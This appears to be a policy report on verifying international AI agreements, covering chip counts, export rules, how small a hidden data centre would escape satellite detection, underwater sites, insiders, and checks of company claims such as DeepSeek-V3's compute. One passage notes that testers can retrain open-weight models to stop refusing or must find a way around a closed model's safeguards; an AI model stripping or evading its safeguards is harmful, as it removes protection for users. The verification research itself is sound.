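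The chips in a training run exchange their results inside the data centre, so the developer can be on another continent. ChinaTalk's argument that the delay in sending data over long distances might prevent Chinese developers from using rented chips for large training runs is therefore unconvincing. EconoTimes reports that Alibaba, Tencent and smaller Chinese companies used the capacity they rented for tasks that included training.

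Public ownership figures don't show who uses rented chips, because they credit the chips to their owners. This includes the chips in the computers that OpenAI and Anthropic rent. Notifications could leave out rented chips entirely. Suppose the United States and China each declared the chips that their own companies own on their own soil. Neither declaration would include a Singaporean company's chips in Malaysia, even if a Chinese developer was training a frontier model on them.

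In November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule on remote use of advanced chips, which took effect on the 19th, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Exporters now need a licence to supply these chips for data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies whose headquarters or parent company is in China or another country under an American arms embargo. They also need a licence to supply them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, although many American-owned buyers are exempt. Overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies must identify their end users, according to Tang's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

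If data centres comply, Washington will have usage records that no public analyst has been able to assemble, but Beijing will not get equivalent information about what American developers rent. The rule also relies on countries with their own priorities. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said his government helps with American checks but added, "We do not enforce America's export controls" (IANS's *US curbs exports to Megaspeed, Alibaba unit* (2026)).

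### Testing a declaration against the count

A rival could use these figures to test a declaration of national computing capacity. ChinaTalk's estimates for chips inside China add up to about 1.8 million H100-equivalents. If Beijing declared 600,000, that would be too low even if no chips had been smuggled, because the low estimates for legal purchases and domestic chips alone total 955,000. Declarations of 1.5 million and 2 million would both be believable.

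China may already have published such a figure. A reader's comment under the ChinaTalk article cites a government speech that put the country's AI computing at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. One petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly what an H100 can do with 16-bit numbers. The total is therefore about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, close to ChinaTalk's figure, if the officials counted 16-bit operations, but only 0.8 million if they counted 8-bit operations, so a notification would have to specify which type it counts.

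China could check an American chip total more easily than the United States could check a Chinese one, because the main American sellers and buyers publish accounts for their investors.

Rivals can also check reports of large purchases when the buyer publishes accounts. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that Oracle would spend $40 billion on 400,000 Nvidia chips for the Stargate site in Abilene. Epoch AI noted that this many chips should cost about $20 billion. Oracle's total capital spending over four recent quarters was only about $35 billion. Either the $40 billion covered more than the chips or the report was wrong. Rivals could make the same comparisons if a government announced an order this large.

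Accounts are much less useful for locating chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has matched 78% of the world's computing capacity to named owners but has identified the buildings for only 15%. The number of chips without a known owner gives a rough upper limit on how many hidden sites could hold, but verifying a notice that 50,000 chips are at a particular address requires either a check at that address or chips that can prove where they are.

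A chip count also can't show what the owner does with the chips. Google's purchase records look the same whether its own AI laboratory or outside customers use the chips.

A rival can check the timing of a delivery only roughly. Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave took about three months to put new chips to work in early 2025 and about five weeks by the end of the year. If a government announced that 100,000 chips would start work on 1 March, a rival might eventually confirm the purchase from the company's quarterly accounts, but could not tell from them whether the chips started work in March or May.

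## How much computing capacity could stay hidden?

A chip count may show that some chips are missing, but it can't show which building they are in. If a government leaves a whole site out of its notifications, its rival has to find that site without an address or a date. Koopmanschap and Barten tried to work out how small a site would have to be for outsiders to probably miss it.

They divide the enforcement of an AI agreement into three tasks: tracking new chips as factories make them, monitoring the chips at known sites, and finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the amount of computing that matters shrinks. Inspectors can monitor known chips at a site of any size, but a smaller hidden site is harder to find because it gives off less heat, employs fewer people and resembles a larger number of ordinary buildings.

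| Site in H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Typical cooling | Where similar cooling is found | Data centres worldwide with at least this power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly much larger buildings | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hotels, hospitals, supermarkets | Between the other two rows |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Small outdoor units | 43% of American commercial buildings | 10,000 to 30,000 |

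The counts in the last column come from a 2023 estimate by Pilz and Heim, and probably leave out many Chinese sites.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites are mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is trying to hide them. At 1,000, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hotel or hospital. At 100, the whole site fits inside a 12-metre shipping container. If the operator is trying to hide the site, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000, although they think one of 100,000 would be difficult to conceal.

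Other ways of searching have similar limits. Aircraft take sharper pictures than satellites, but these also show only the outside of a building, and a state can close its airspace. Getting electricity records requires a utility's cooperation, and a steady load of 10 MW could come from a paper mill or a cryptocurrency mine. Seismic sensors might pick up the vibration of pumps and fans even underground, but only from nearby, so they are better for confirming a suspicion than for searching a country.

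### The evidence for 10 megawatts

The main test behind the 10 MW figure used Joshua Clymer's *Data Center Classifier* (2025), a program that predicts from satellite images whether a building is a data centre. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it recognised every data centre in its sample above 10 MW and missed every one below. The four it missed had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW.

The exact limit is uncertain because the sample apparently contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW. The program might have recognised a site of 5 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten also don't say how many larger sites the program identified correctly. If there were 30, its perfect score would still be compatible with a true miss rate of almost 10%.

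Recognising a data centre in a picture is also easier than searching a country for one. Suppose a program wrongly flags one building in a thousand, and the country has five million commercial buildings. Analysts would have to work through 5,000 false leads to find only a few real sites.

Koopmanschap and Barten warn that their figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on a single open-source analysis. That analysis shows that a site of that size can be detected, but it does not establish the smallest size that can be. More effort might reveal smaller sites, and intelligence agencies may have better methods than the published ones.

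For public analysts, the practical limit may be higher than 10 MW. Clymer's program already had the pictures, but Epoch AI usually needs a lead before it can study one. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI acknowledged that some sites are too obscure to appear in news, rumours or existing databases, and that the many data centres below 100 MW could together hold a significant amount of AI computing.

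Analysts outside government have found large undeclared sites before. Good Authority's *Commercial satellites, not U.S. intelligence, revealed China's missile program* describes how they used commercial images to expose Chinese missile silos. Planet, which supplied the images, says its satellites photograph all the land on Earth every day. But silos under construction in open desert stand out far more than another large building on an industrial estate.

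The 10 MW limit applies to power, and the computing capacity of a 10 MW site depends on its chips. Such a site would support about 4,800 H100-equivalents at the ratio of computing to power that Epoch AI estimated for Huawei's Horinger campus, and about 50,000 at the ratio it projects for the building due to open at Google's Omaha site in 2028. Outsiders could therefore miss about ten times as much computing even if they remain as good at finding buildings.

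### A ceiling from missing chips

The number of unaccounted-for chips sets a separate upper limit on the size of any hidden cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace many of the 4.5 million chips that Epoch AI has not matched to a named company, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for.

This ceiling is too high to be much use for a single building, because a million H100-equivalents would draw about 1,000 MW on their figures, and a site that large would be very hard to hide. The ceiling is more useful for small sites, which satellites are likely to miss, because it limits how many there could be. A million chips could fill at most 100 hidden sites of 10,000 each.

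The calculation also assumes that chips with known owners are not in hidden buildings. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* tracks who owns chips, but analysts have matched only a small share of those chips to an address. A company could buy chips openly and install them in a building it never announced. Since American companies own most of the world's AI chips, the ceiling does not reliably show how much the United States could hide.

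The ceiling of a million is uncertain even as a count of chips without known owners. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) corrected a double-counting of Oracle's chips that was as large as the ceiling. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty, because Epoch AI's estimate of the number of chips smuggled into China ranges up to 1.6 million. One company's missing chips could be enough for a large site. Epoch AI estimates that Megaspeed's roughly 50,000 unaccounted-for chips are equivalent to about 111,000 H100s.

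The upper limit on hidden capacity will probably also rise. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was doubling every nine months. If the same share of sales remains unaccounted for, the computing power that goes missing each quarter will also double every nine months.

### Data centres under the sea

A data centre on the seabed would have no roof or cooling towers for a satellite to photograph. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) examined whether a state could use one to train a frontier model in secret.

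An underwater data centre consists of sealed capsules cooled by the surrounding water, with a cable to shore for power and data. Microsoft ran one with 864 servers off Orkney, Scotland, from 2018 to 2020. It drew 240 kilowatts, and fewer than 1% of the servers failed. The Chinese company Highlander operates small ones commercially off Hainan.

Teague and colleagues estimate that a training run on 100,000 H100s would need 150 to 200 MW, spread over 75 to 100 capsules of 2 MW each. They consider the power supply and cooling manageable, because submarine cables already carry much larger loads and cold water is plentiful. Nobody has independently verified a fully submerged capsule as powerful as 2 MW.

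Repairs would be the biggest obstacle. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. If faults rose in proportion to the number of chips, a run on 100,000 chips would stop about every half hour. A technician on land can clean a connector or plug a cable back in, but the operator of an underwater site would need a lot of spare equipment already connected, or would have to raise the capsules. Teague and colleagues conclude that only a wealthy state that cared more about secrecy than about cost or speed could manage this.

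Heat would rarely reveal a working site. In most open coastal waters, the site would warm the surface by less than the natural variation of 0.3 to 0.5°C. In a calm lake, the warming might reach 0.7°C, or 2.4°C in summer, when the warm upper layer mixes less with the water below. SatVu's new thermal satellite would not solve the problem, because its camera lacks the infrared channels needed to measure sea temperature accurately.

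Sound is slightly more promising. The transformers in the capsules would hum steadily at 100 or 120 cycles a second, and a floating listening device might hear them from 5 to 20 kilometres away. At that range, the device would usually be inside the other state's territorial waters, which extend 22 kilometres from the coast. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations also hum at these frequencies, so the sound alone would not identify a data centre. An underwater drone with sonar could produce a recognisable image, but Teague and colleagues think an agreement would need to expressly permit such searches.

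Satellites can watch the construction of an underwater site, although they cannot see the capsules at the depths of today's commercial sites, about 35 metres. Only about 60 ships lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of those can lay the heavy power cables such a site requires. Analysts can follow these ships through radar images and the identification signals that commercial vessels broadcast. They can also watch the few shipyards that can build the capsules. Maintenance visits would give them further chances to spot the site. The method could fail if the operator had laid the cable before anyone was watching, or if the work looked like an ordinary commercial project.

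Teague and colleagues consider underground sites and sites disguised as ordinary industrial buildings much easier ways to evade an agreement. Builders can deliver equipment to a disguised building in normal shipments, and staff can come and go without attracting attention. A rival worried about omissions therefore has more reason to study unremarkable buildings on land than to search the seabed.

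### What moves the limit

More efficient training makes small hidden sites more useful. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* uses a 2024 estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of about three each year, and later estimates of the rate are higher. At the 2024 rate, a model that takes 100,000 H100s to train today would take about 10,000 two years from now, over a training run of the same length.

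The same advances would help developers with large, open sites, so a model from a small hidden site would probably still be behind the frontier. That offers some reassurance to a government that fears losing its lead, but not to one that fears a particular ability, such as breaking into its power grid, because the ability remains dangerous after better models appear.

Developers can also spread a training run over many sites. *Mechanisms* judges that a state could probably hide clusters of 5,000 chips, with each cluster drawing about as much power as 5,500 American homes. Twenty of these clusters would contain 100,000 chips. Even if splitting the run made it 30% more expensive, a government determined to break an agreement could afford it.

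So far, the public evidence for training over long distances comes from fairly small models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites startups that have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) using computers on several continents. Meta's largest Llama 3 model had 405 billion. The review warns that large training runs could become physically undetectable within a decade if the technique keeps improving.

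Better sensors make computing capacity harder to hide. SatVu told DataCentreNews UK that a future group of thermal satellites could pass over a site up to 20 times a day. Frequent images could reveal that a supposed warehouse stays hot all night, or show when a new site starts up. They would be less useful for a 1 MW site, because hospitals and cold stores also run their cooling day and night.

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if governments tracked every new AI chip from the factory, they would only have to search for hidden chips made before the tracking began.

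### People who know

Insiders can reveal a site that has no visible signs of computing activity. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* counts the people whom developers publicly credited for their models: 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. These lists probably leave out most of the people who built and maintained the data centres. Hiding a site usually involves even more people, such as those who dig the tunnel or disguise the building.

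Spreading a run over many sites makes each site harder to see but tends to increase the number of people who know about the run. However, a government could limit that knowledge to a small group that it vets and watches closely. Automation may also reduce the number of engineers a project needs, although people would still have to build and repair the data centres.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* suggests that some insiders might report a secret AI project because it frightens them. It also considers paying informants, but warns that other governments may see this as paying their citizens to betray their country. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes secure and anonymous channels for reporting such projects. It says the search for them would probably resemble past searches for secret weapons programmes,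 which relied on human sources and intercepted communications.

The two verification papers disagree about lie detection. *Verifying Restrictions* proposes funding research into it and using it to screen researchers and officials. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* says a reliable lie detector would make interviews more useful but, because governments could abuse it, does not recommend developing one.

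National intelligence agencies may be the most likely to hear from an insider first. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from national agencies. Depending on these agencies helps powerful states more than weak ones, which may have to rely on what an ally chooses to share.

An employee can report an omission only if she knows what her government has told its rival. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes letting staff see some of their employer's claims in confidence and meet inspectors regularly. An engineer who saw a list of declared sites could then notice that hers was missing. But the government that might be hiding the site would have to agree to both measures. Without its agreement, an engineer who contacted a foreign government could go to prison for espionage, even if the notifications were voluntary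 and the site was legal.

### What silence can tell a rival

A government can trust a rival's silence more when its own search would probably have found any undeclared site. Suppose the government thinks there is a 20% chance that the rival has an undeclared site of a certain size. If its search would find 95% of such sites, finding nothing lowers that chance to about 1%, but if the search would find only 10% of them, the chance falls only to about 18%.

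By Koopmanschap and Barten's estimates, a search that finds nothing is good evidence that there is no unconcealed site of 100,000 H100-equivalents, but almost no evidence that there isn't one of 1,000. For concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000, nobody has published a detection rate that a government could use. The searcher's chances improve somewhat over time, because a site of 10,000 would need most of a year for a run of 10²⁶ operations, and an insider could come forward at any point.

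Two governments could require notice only of sites large enough for the other to find. A lack of notice would then be better evidence that no such site exists, but the agreement would not cover smaller sites, however capable the models at those sites became.

If an agreement provided for notifications but no inspections, a government might be able to conceal a training run at a well-known data centre by not reporting it, since the building and its power use would arouse no suspicion. A secret site would be worth the extra cost mainly if rivals could check what was running at the known sites.

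## How well have independent analysts tested public claims?

Governments have not yet published AI notifications that outsiders could check, but companies often make similar statements, such as that construction has begun, a building is finished or a site draws a certain amount of power. Open-source analysts have checked enough of these statements against pictures and records to have a track record, which includes mistakes. Most of that record concerns buildings and power supplies, because claims about training, such as those of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, involve much less that can be photographed.

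### Who the analysts are and who pays them

Epoch AI is a non-profit that relies mainly on donations and publishes a free data-centre database. Epoch AI's *Our funding* lists $22.7 million in October 2026 from Coefficient Giving, an American philanthropic funder, and another $2.74 million in March for the data-centre tracker. It also lists work with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, investment firms and government bodies. Epoch AI invests some of its money in semiconductor and AI shares, so it has a small stake in the industry it measures.

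The Federation of American Scientists published the most detailed comparison of company claims with satellite images. A fellowship at GovAI, a research centre on AI policy, paid for the study. Its author had earlier helped annotate images for Epoch AI and reused some of that project's information, so agreement between the Federation and Epoch AI is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate teams.

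SemiAnalysis, a research firm, sells its data-centre model to companies and publishes selected results in a newsletter. Journalists and local campaigners also check claims, usually at a single site. The Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal group that campaigns against pollution in Memphis, Tennessee, produced some of the best evidence about an AI data centre because it was worried about smog.

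### Steel at Ajman

On 15 October 2024 Khazna, a data-centre builder in the United Arab Emirates, said it had broken ground on a 100 MW site at Ajman with 20 data halls. Images of the site show that this was accurate. A free Sentinel-2 image from the day before the announcement shows the outline of the site and a dark line of disturbed earth. A sharper image taken a month later shows that the line was the beginning of a road.

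On 21 April 2025, Khazna said that the "steel structures" were complete. But an image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations and bare ground across much of the eastern end. A very fast builder might have put up some steel in the 18 days between, but later images are stronger evidence against the claim. In late May and June, builders were still covering the foundations with what looks like concrete, and the metal frame was only nearing completion in late August.

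The Federation concedes that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". The company could, for instance, have meant factory-made parts waiting for assembly. Khazna had originally promised that the site would be operational by the third quarter of 2025, but its April update put the end of the first phase in December 2026. A company trying to hide slow progress would hardly have announced such a long delay in the same update. The pictures show that the building's frame was unfinished, but not whether Khazna lied, exaggerated or used the term loosely.

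Two governments could avoid this argument by announcing only stages that a satellite can see and that both have defined in advance. "The roof covers the whole building" would leave less room for dispute than "the steel structures are complete".

### Turbines in Memphis

xAI opened its Colossus data centre in Memphis in 2024 and used gas turbines to power it until it had enough electricity from the grid. In spring 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center obtained aerial photographs that showed 35 turbines. Thermal images taken about a month later showed at least 33 of them running, according to All Global News' *XAI Lawsuit*.

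The count was right, but some of the people who used it compared it with a permit that did not yet exist. The Federation wrote that xAI had been offered permits for 15 temporary turbines in 2024, and Data Center Dynamics' *xAI doubles number of onsite gas turbines at Memphis data center* also reported that the company had permission for 15. But the timeline in Southern Environmental Law Center's *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI* shows that xAI applied for those 15 only in January 2025. The Southern Environmental Law Center (2025) said that the company had installed all 35 turbines without any permit. The center was a party to the dispute, but its account fits the fact that the authorities did not approve the 15 until July 2025. A rival checking a notification could likewise count correctly but misread what the other government had declared.

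A satellite image taken on 1 July 2025 showed at least 24 turbines, still more than the new permit allowed. By October the Federation could see only 12 and concluded that xAI was now within its legal limit.

That was true only of the original site. Anyone who watched only that site would have missed the turbines for Colossus 2, a second data centre that xAI was building in Memphis. Those turbines were across the state border in Southaven, Mississippi, where Cleanview, which tracks power projects, counted about 59 in satellite images from mid-May 2026. Mississippi had issued a permit in March for 41 permanent generators, but xAI had not yet installed any of them. The campaign group Earthjustice is helping to sue the company over 27 turbines that it says had no permit. Journalists used a thermal drone to film unpermitted turbines running nearly two weeks after the federal environment agency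 had ruled that they needed permits.

The estimate of the first site's power was a much weaker test than the turbine count. Epoch AI's method gave a range of roughly 200 to 500 MW based on the cooling equipment. The Federation found this consistent with a published figure of 300 MW, but a figure of 220 or 480 MW would have fit just as well.

Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* now gives a narrower estimate for the site, of 340 MW of IT power and 230,000 chips. Anthropic, which had agreed to rent all of the site's computing capacity, announced in May 2026 that it would get more than 300 MW and over 220,000 chips. The similar chip counts are weaker evidence than they seem, because Epoch AI had relied on figures from Elon Musk, xAI's founder, and Anthropic presumably got its figures from xAI.

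### The gigawatt at Colossus 2

Epoch AI made a mistake about xAI's Colossus 2 and corrected it in public. In November 2025 it forecast that the site would reach 1 GW of facility power in February 2026, exactly a year after workers began clearing the land. xAI had projected a 12-month build, so Epoch AI had probably trusted the company's schedule.

By January 2026 Musk was presenting xAI's Colossus 2 as a 1 GW facility with 550,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. Epoch AI examined new images and found enough cooling for only about 350 MW. It said the site could not run that many chips at full power even in winter, and moved its own forecast to May. Tom's Hardware based its article *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* on this analysis, and 3DTested (2026) reposted the article.

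Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* lists the first 110,000 chips at 239 MW of IT power. At that rate, 550,000 chips would need about 1,200 MW, more than three times the cooling capacity estimated from the pictures. The objection to Musk's claim would therefore hold even if the cooling estimate were off by a factor of two.

The revised forecast turned out to be about right.

| Date in 2026 | IT power | Facility power, at Epoch AI's usual overhead of 40% |
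|---|---|---|
| 13 January | 239 MW | 335 MW |
| 6 April | 490 MW | 686 MW |
| 15 June | 946 MW | 1,324 MW |

By these figures, the site passed 1 GW between early April and mid-June. The June figure relies heavily on an investor filing by SpaceX, which had acquired xAI in February. Epoch AI's own count of the cooling equipment supported only about 850 MW of IT power, but that would still put the whole site above 1 GW. Cleanview's turbine count gives some further support, because Colossus 2 had no grid power in mid-May and the turbines could generate about 1.3 GW.

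SpaceX's *S-1/A* also shows how a company can make such a claim harder to refute. It says that the company was the first to deploy a "gigawatt-scale" training cluster. Its glossary applies the term to anything "designed to generate, transmit, or consume" about a gigawatt or more, so a site could meet the definition while drawing only a third of a gigawatt. If a government used the term in a notification, a rival would have to ask whether it meant designed capacity or actual power use.

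Epoch AI's other forecasts from November 2025 have had mixed results. It expected four more American sites to reach 1 GW of facility power between January and July 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Data centers*, Amazon's New Carlisle site had passed that level by late November 2026, with 1,037 MW of IT power alone. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene had 824 MW of IT power, which would put the whole site at roughly 1 GW or a little more. But Meta's Prometheus had 676 MW and Microsoft's site near Atlanta had 636 MW. Even with the 20% overhead that Epoch AI normally assumes for large companies like these, both were well short of 1 GW six and eight months after their forecast dates.

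Analysts have therefore been better at identifying what has been built on a site than at predicting when construction will finish. A government that receives a notice of a future opening date should treat an outside forecast as another uncertain prediction, especially if it is based on the builder's schedule.

### How much of the world is in the catalogue?

These cases all concern sites that analysts had already found. Epoch AI's catalogue has grown quickly since its launch.

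| Date | Sites | Estimated share of the world's AI computing capacity |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 13 | 15% |
| March 2026 | Not stated | 26% |
| September 2026 | 86 | 44% |
| Early December 2026 | About 99 | 46% |

The March figure comes from Epoch AI's analysis *Largest AI Data Center*, and the September figure from its *AI data centers*. The 15% that Koopmanschap and Barten cited is therefore out of date. But Epoch AI's latest estimate of the catalogue's share of the world's AI computing capacity has a 90% confidence interval of 30 to 79%.

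Data centres missing from Epoch AI's catalogue are not necessarily hidden. With some exceptions, the catalogue leaves out data centres that opened before 2024, and it includes American sites only if they will have at least roughly 100 MW of IT power when complete. Epoch AI uses a lower threshold abroad to balance the coverage, but most of the sites are still in the United States. A rival checking a notice is more likely to find an entry for a giant site in Texas than for a medium-sized one in Sichuan.

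### More to read in America than in China

Analysts in the Memphis cases relied on an unusual amount of public information. The local utility marked its substations on a Google Earth picture and gave the capacity of each. SpaceX described its chips and power in a document for investors, who can sue over false statements. Campaigners obtained xAI's submissions to the federal environment agency through a freedom-of-information request, and E&E News' *XAI wants to bring more gas turbines to Memphis* reported that the proposed power supply would require 40 to 90 turbines. The accounts of Solaris, a turbine rental company listed on the New York Stock Exchange, also helped. SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2* reported that about 400 MW of Solaris's 600 MW fleet served xAI.

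Epoch AI had far less evidence about Huawei's Horinger campus, and relied partly on small clues such as cars parked outside one building. One report suggests that the campus could grow to 50 buildings, but Epoch AI could not confirm this.

The Chinese government publishes national totals. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) cites 633 large and very large data centres in 2023 and a target for the country's total computing capacity in 2025. These totals are of little help in checking a notice about one building. Analysts also sometimes withhold details. *GPU Clusters* (Pilz, Rahman and colleagues) anonymises the Chinese systems in its database and rounds their specifications, so readers cannot check those entries against a picture.

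Because of this gap, a notice's value would depend on who sent it. Beijing could often check an American announcement of a large new data centre against the permit, the utility's statements and local news before buying any satellite images. Washington would depend much more on satellites and spies to check a similar announcement from Beijing. ChinaTalk hopes that the American government secretly has a better estimate of China's computing capacity than ChinaTalk's own analysts could produce.

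Beijing might also think it would give up more than it gained from an exchange of notices, because it would be revealing the kinds of information that the United States largely publishes already. That argument has some force for construction, but much less for training runs, internal deployment and the identity of tenants, which American companies often keep secret too.

### Would a rival government believe them?

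Chinese officials would have reasons to doubt an American analyst's report. Epoch AI, for example, advises Western governments and says that it cannot always publish its work for them on sensitive topics. It also mishandled a conflict of interest when OpenAI funded its mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath. Epoch AI admits in *What is Epoch?* that it told only those contributors who asked. Some other outside researchers work closely with intelligence agencies. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite pictures for the American government, works with outside contributors on articles for publication. NGA's *2025 Tearline Yearbook* (2025) lists China's petrochemical industry among their subjects.

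However, Epoch AI has contradicted powerful Americans, including a client. It evaluated models for xAI in 2025 and publicly disputed Elon Musk's claim about Colossus 2 in January 2026. A Chinese official might reply that exposing an American company's exaggeration does not harm the United States. A better test would be a case in which American analysts found a large American site that the US government had failed to declare.

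A rival does not need to trust the analyst if it can repeat the work. The Federation gives the coordinates and date of each picture of Ajman, so Chinese analysts could buy the same images, or use their own satellites, and look for the steel themselves. They could also recount the cooling units at Colossus 2. They could not repeat SemiAnalysis' calculations as easily, because only paying customers can get the full model. New pictures would also not establish which chips were inside.

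### What public evidence adds to secret intelligence

The American and Chinese governments can point their own satellites at a site when they choose, but disclosing secret intelligence carries risks. Showing a secret picture can reveal how sharp the camera is, and quoting an informant can put that person in danger. Commercial pictures avoid both risks, so if the United States doubted a Chinese notice, it could show China one and ask for an explanation without disclosing the intelligence that had told it where to look.

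Public evidence is even more useful to governments that have no satellites. Epoch AI researcher Jean-Stanislas Denain, quoted by TechSpot, said that insiders have a lot of proprietary data but many other people do not. A small country worried about an American or Chinese AI project could at least check the construction of a large site without asking an ally for secret files. An international body could do the same for its members, as the International Atomic Energy Agency already does with a team that studies satellite images of nuclear sites.

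Commercial pictures have practical limits, though. The Federation found that old images are easier to get than new ones, and that a recent sharp image can cost several thousand dollars. Its pictures of Ajman have a gap of almost eight weeks between early April and late May 2025, when the company made its claim about the steel. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* relies on a single high-resolution image, from November 2025, for a site that Epoch AI expects to hold about 2 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI also considered the delay at Ajman when estimating the opening date, which is a sensible way to fill a gap but is not an observation of the site.

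A supplier or its government can also cut off access. In March 2025, during the war in Ukraine, the United States temporarily blocked Ukraine from an American government service that provided commercial satellite images. The images came from Maxar, whose imaging business, now called Vantor, is one of Epoch AI's suppliers. Epoch AI also buys images from the European company Airbus and uses free ones from Sentinel-2. A government checking American notifications would be wise to use non-American sources too, since the United States might restrict its sharpest images during a crisis, when a rival would most want them.

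## Do later releases confirm or expose earlier notifications?

Even if a government can't confirm a rival's training run by satellite, the run may still produce a model that the public can use. The government can then test the model and compare the results with what the rival announced months earlier.

Suppose government A tells government B in March that a company is training a model of a certain size, and that the model should be good at programming but unable to break into a computer network without help. When the company releases the model in September, B's experts give it programming tasks and test whether it can break into a practice network on its own. If the company has published the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), B's experts can also measure its size directly.

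These tests are better at refuting a notice than at confirming it. If the model breaks into the practice network, A's prediction was wrong. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or B's experts may not have found the right way to use the model.

A release can also expose an omission, because a strong model that A never announced must have come from a training run. But if the agreement required notice only of runs above 10²⁶ operations, B would still have to show that this run exceeded that threshold.

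### Between the training run and the test

The wait for a release can be long. When Epoch AI estimates Chinese developers' spending, it assumes that they use the computing for a model several months before releasing it. In the meantime, the developer may use the model itself. In an unconfirmed transcript of a 2026 investor meeting, translated by Momentum Works (2026), DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that a new model's first goal was to be useful to DeepSeek, so that the company could build the next version faster. Safety concerns lengthen the wait for the models that a rival would most want to test. OpenAI, for example, delayed Astra because of the model's hacking abilities.

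The released model may also differ from the one described in the notification. DeepSeek published a preview of its V4 models in April 2026 and an updated V4-Flash at the end of July. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) notes that the model's size and design had not changed, but that further training had made it much better at programming and other tasks. Someone who tested the July version would have overestimated what the April version could do.

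Developers do not release every model they train. They may keep a model for their own use or abandon it because the results were disappointing. So if A announces a training run and then releases no model, B cannot conclude that the announcement was false.

Safeguards are a further obstacle. Companies train their public models to refuse dangerous requests and often add filters, so when a model refuses to attack a network, a tester cannot easily tell whether it lacks the ability or the safeguards stopped it. If the weights are published, the tester can retrain the model to stop refusing. With a closed model, the tester needs the developer's cooperation or a way around the safeguards.

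Finally, a developer can train its model on the outputs of another developer's model, a technique called distillation. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek Debates*, wrote that some of DeepSeek's training data seemed to come from OpenAI's models. If so, OpenAI had done part of the computing behind DeepSeek's results. A rival who judged DeepSeek's hardware by the quality of its models would then overestimate how much hardware DeepSeek had, and might wrongly accuse Beijing of leaving some out of its notification.

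### Checking the DeepSeek-V3 claim

The best-known test of this kind concerns a claim by a company rather than a government. In December 2024 DeepSeek released V3, a model that performed about as well as leading American ones. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), training took only 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 made for China with the same computing speed but slower connections between chips.

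Outsiders can check whether that figure is plausible.

1. **Find the size of the model.** V3 has 671 billion parameters, but it uses only 37 billion of them for each token, which is a word or part of a word. Engineers call these the active parameters.
2. **Estimate the operations.** Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token: two to run the model and four to work out how to adjust it. DeepSeek reported 14.8 trillion training tokens. Six times 37 billion times 14.8 trillion is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.
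3. **Divide by the chip time.** There are 3,600 seconds in an hour, so 2.788 million chip-hours is about 10¹⁰ chip-seconds. Each chip must have averaged about 330 trillion operations a second.
4. **Compare this with the chip's top speed.** An H800 can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which DeepSeek used for much of the work. The chips would have averaged about a sixth of that speed.

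A sixth is believable, since it falls within the 15 to 35% that Epoch AI normally assumes. In a separate analysis of V3, Epoch AI got about 23% by assuming a slower model of H800 and a 55-day run.

The check could have exposed a large understatement, such as a claim of 300,000 chip-hours, which would have required each chip to run at one and a half times its top speed. But it is too loose to catch a smaller lie. Anyone can confirm the 37 billion active parameters from the published weights, though they have to take DeepSeek's word for the number of training tokens. If the company had used twice as many tokens, its chips would have averaged a third of their top speed, which is also believable.

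The other figures in the report are consistent with one another. DeepSeek reported 180,000 chip-hours for each trillion tokens, or 2.664 million for the main stage of training. On its cluster of 2,048 chips, that would take 54 days, which matches the "less than two months" it reported. A consistency check like this would expose only carelessly falsified figures.

### How much hardware did DeepSeek have?

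The calculation supports DeepSeek's account of one training run, but it doesn't cover earlier experiments or the company's other chips. DeepSeek wrote that its total excluded earlier research and experiments, though much of the public missed this. Newspapers and investors focused on the cost of $5.576 million, which DeepSeek had calculated by assuming a rent of $2 per chip-hour.

Patel and colleagues compared this to quoting one item on a bill of materials as the price of the whole product. *DeepSeek*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, also objected that the total left out hundreds of earlier experiments. Its claim that the total left out the later fine-tuning was wrong, since DeepSeek had counted 5,000 chip-hours for that stage.

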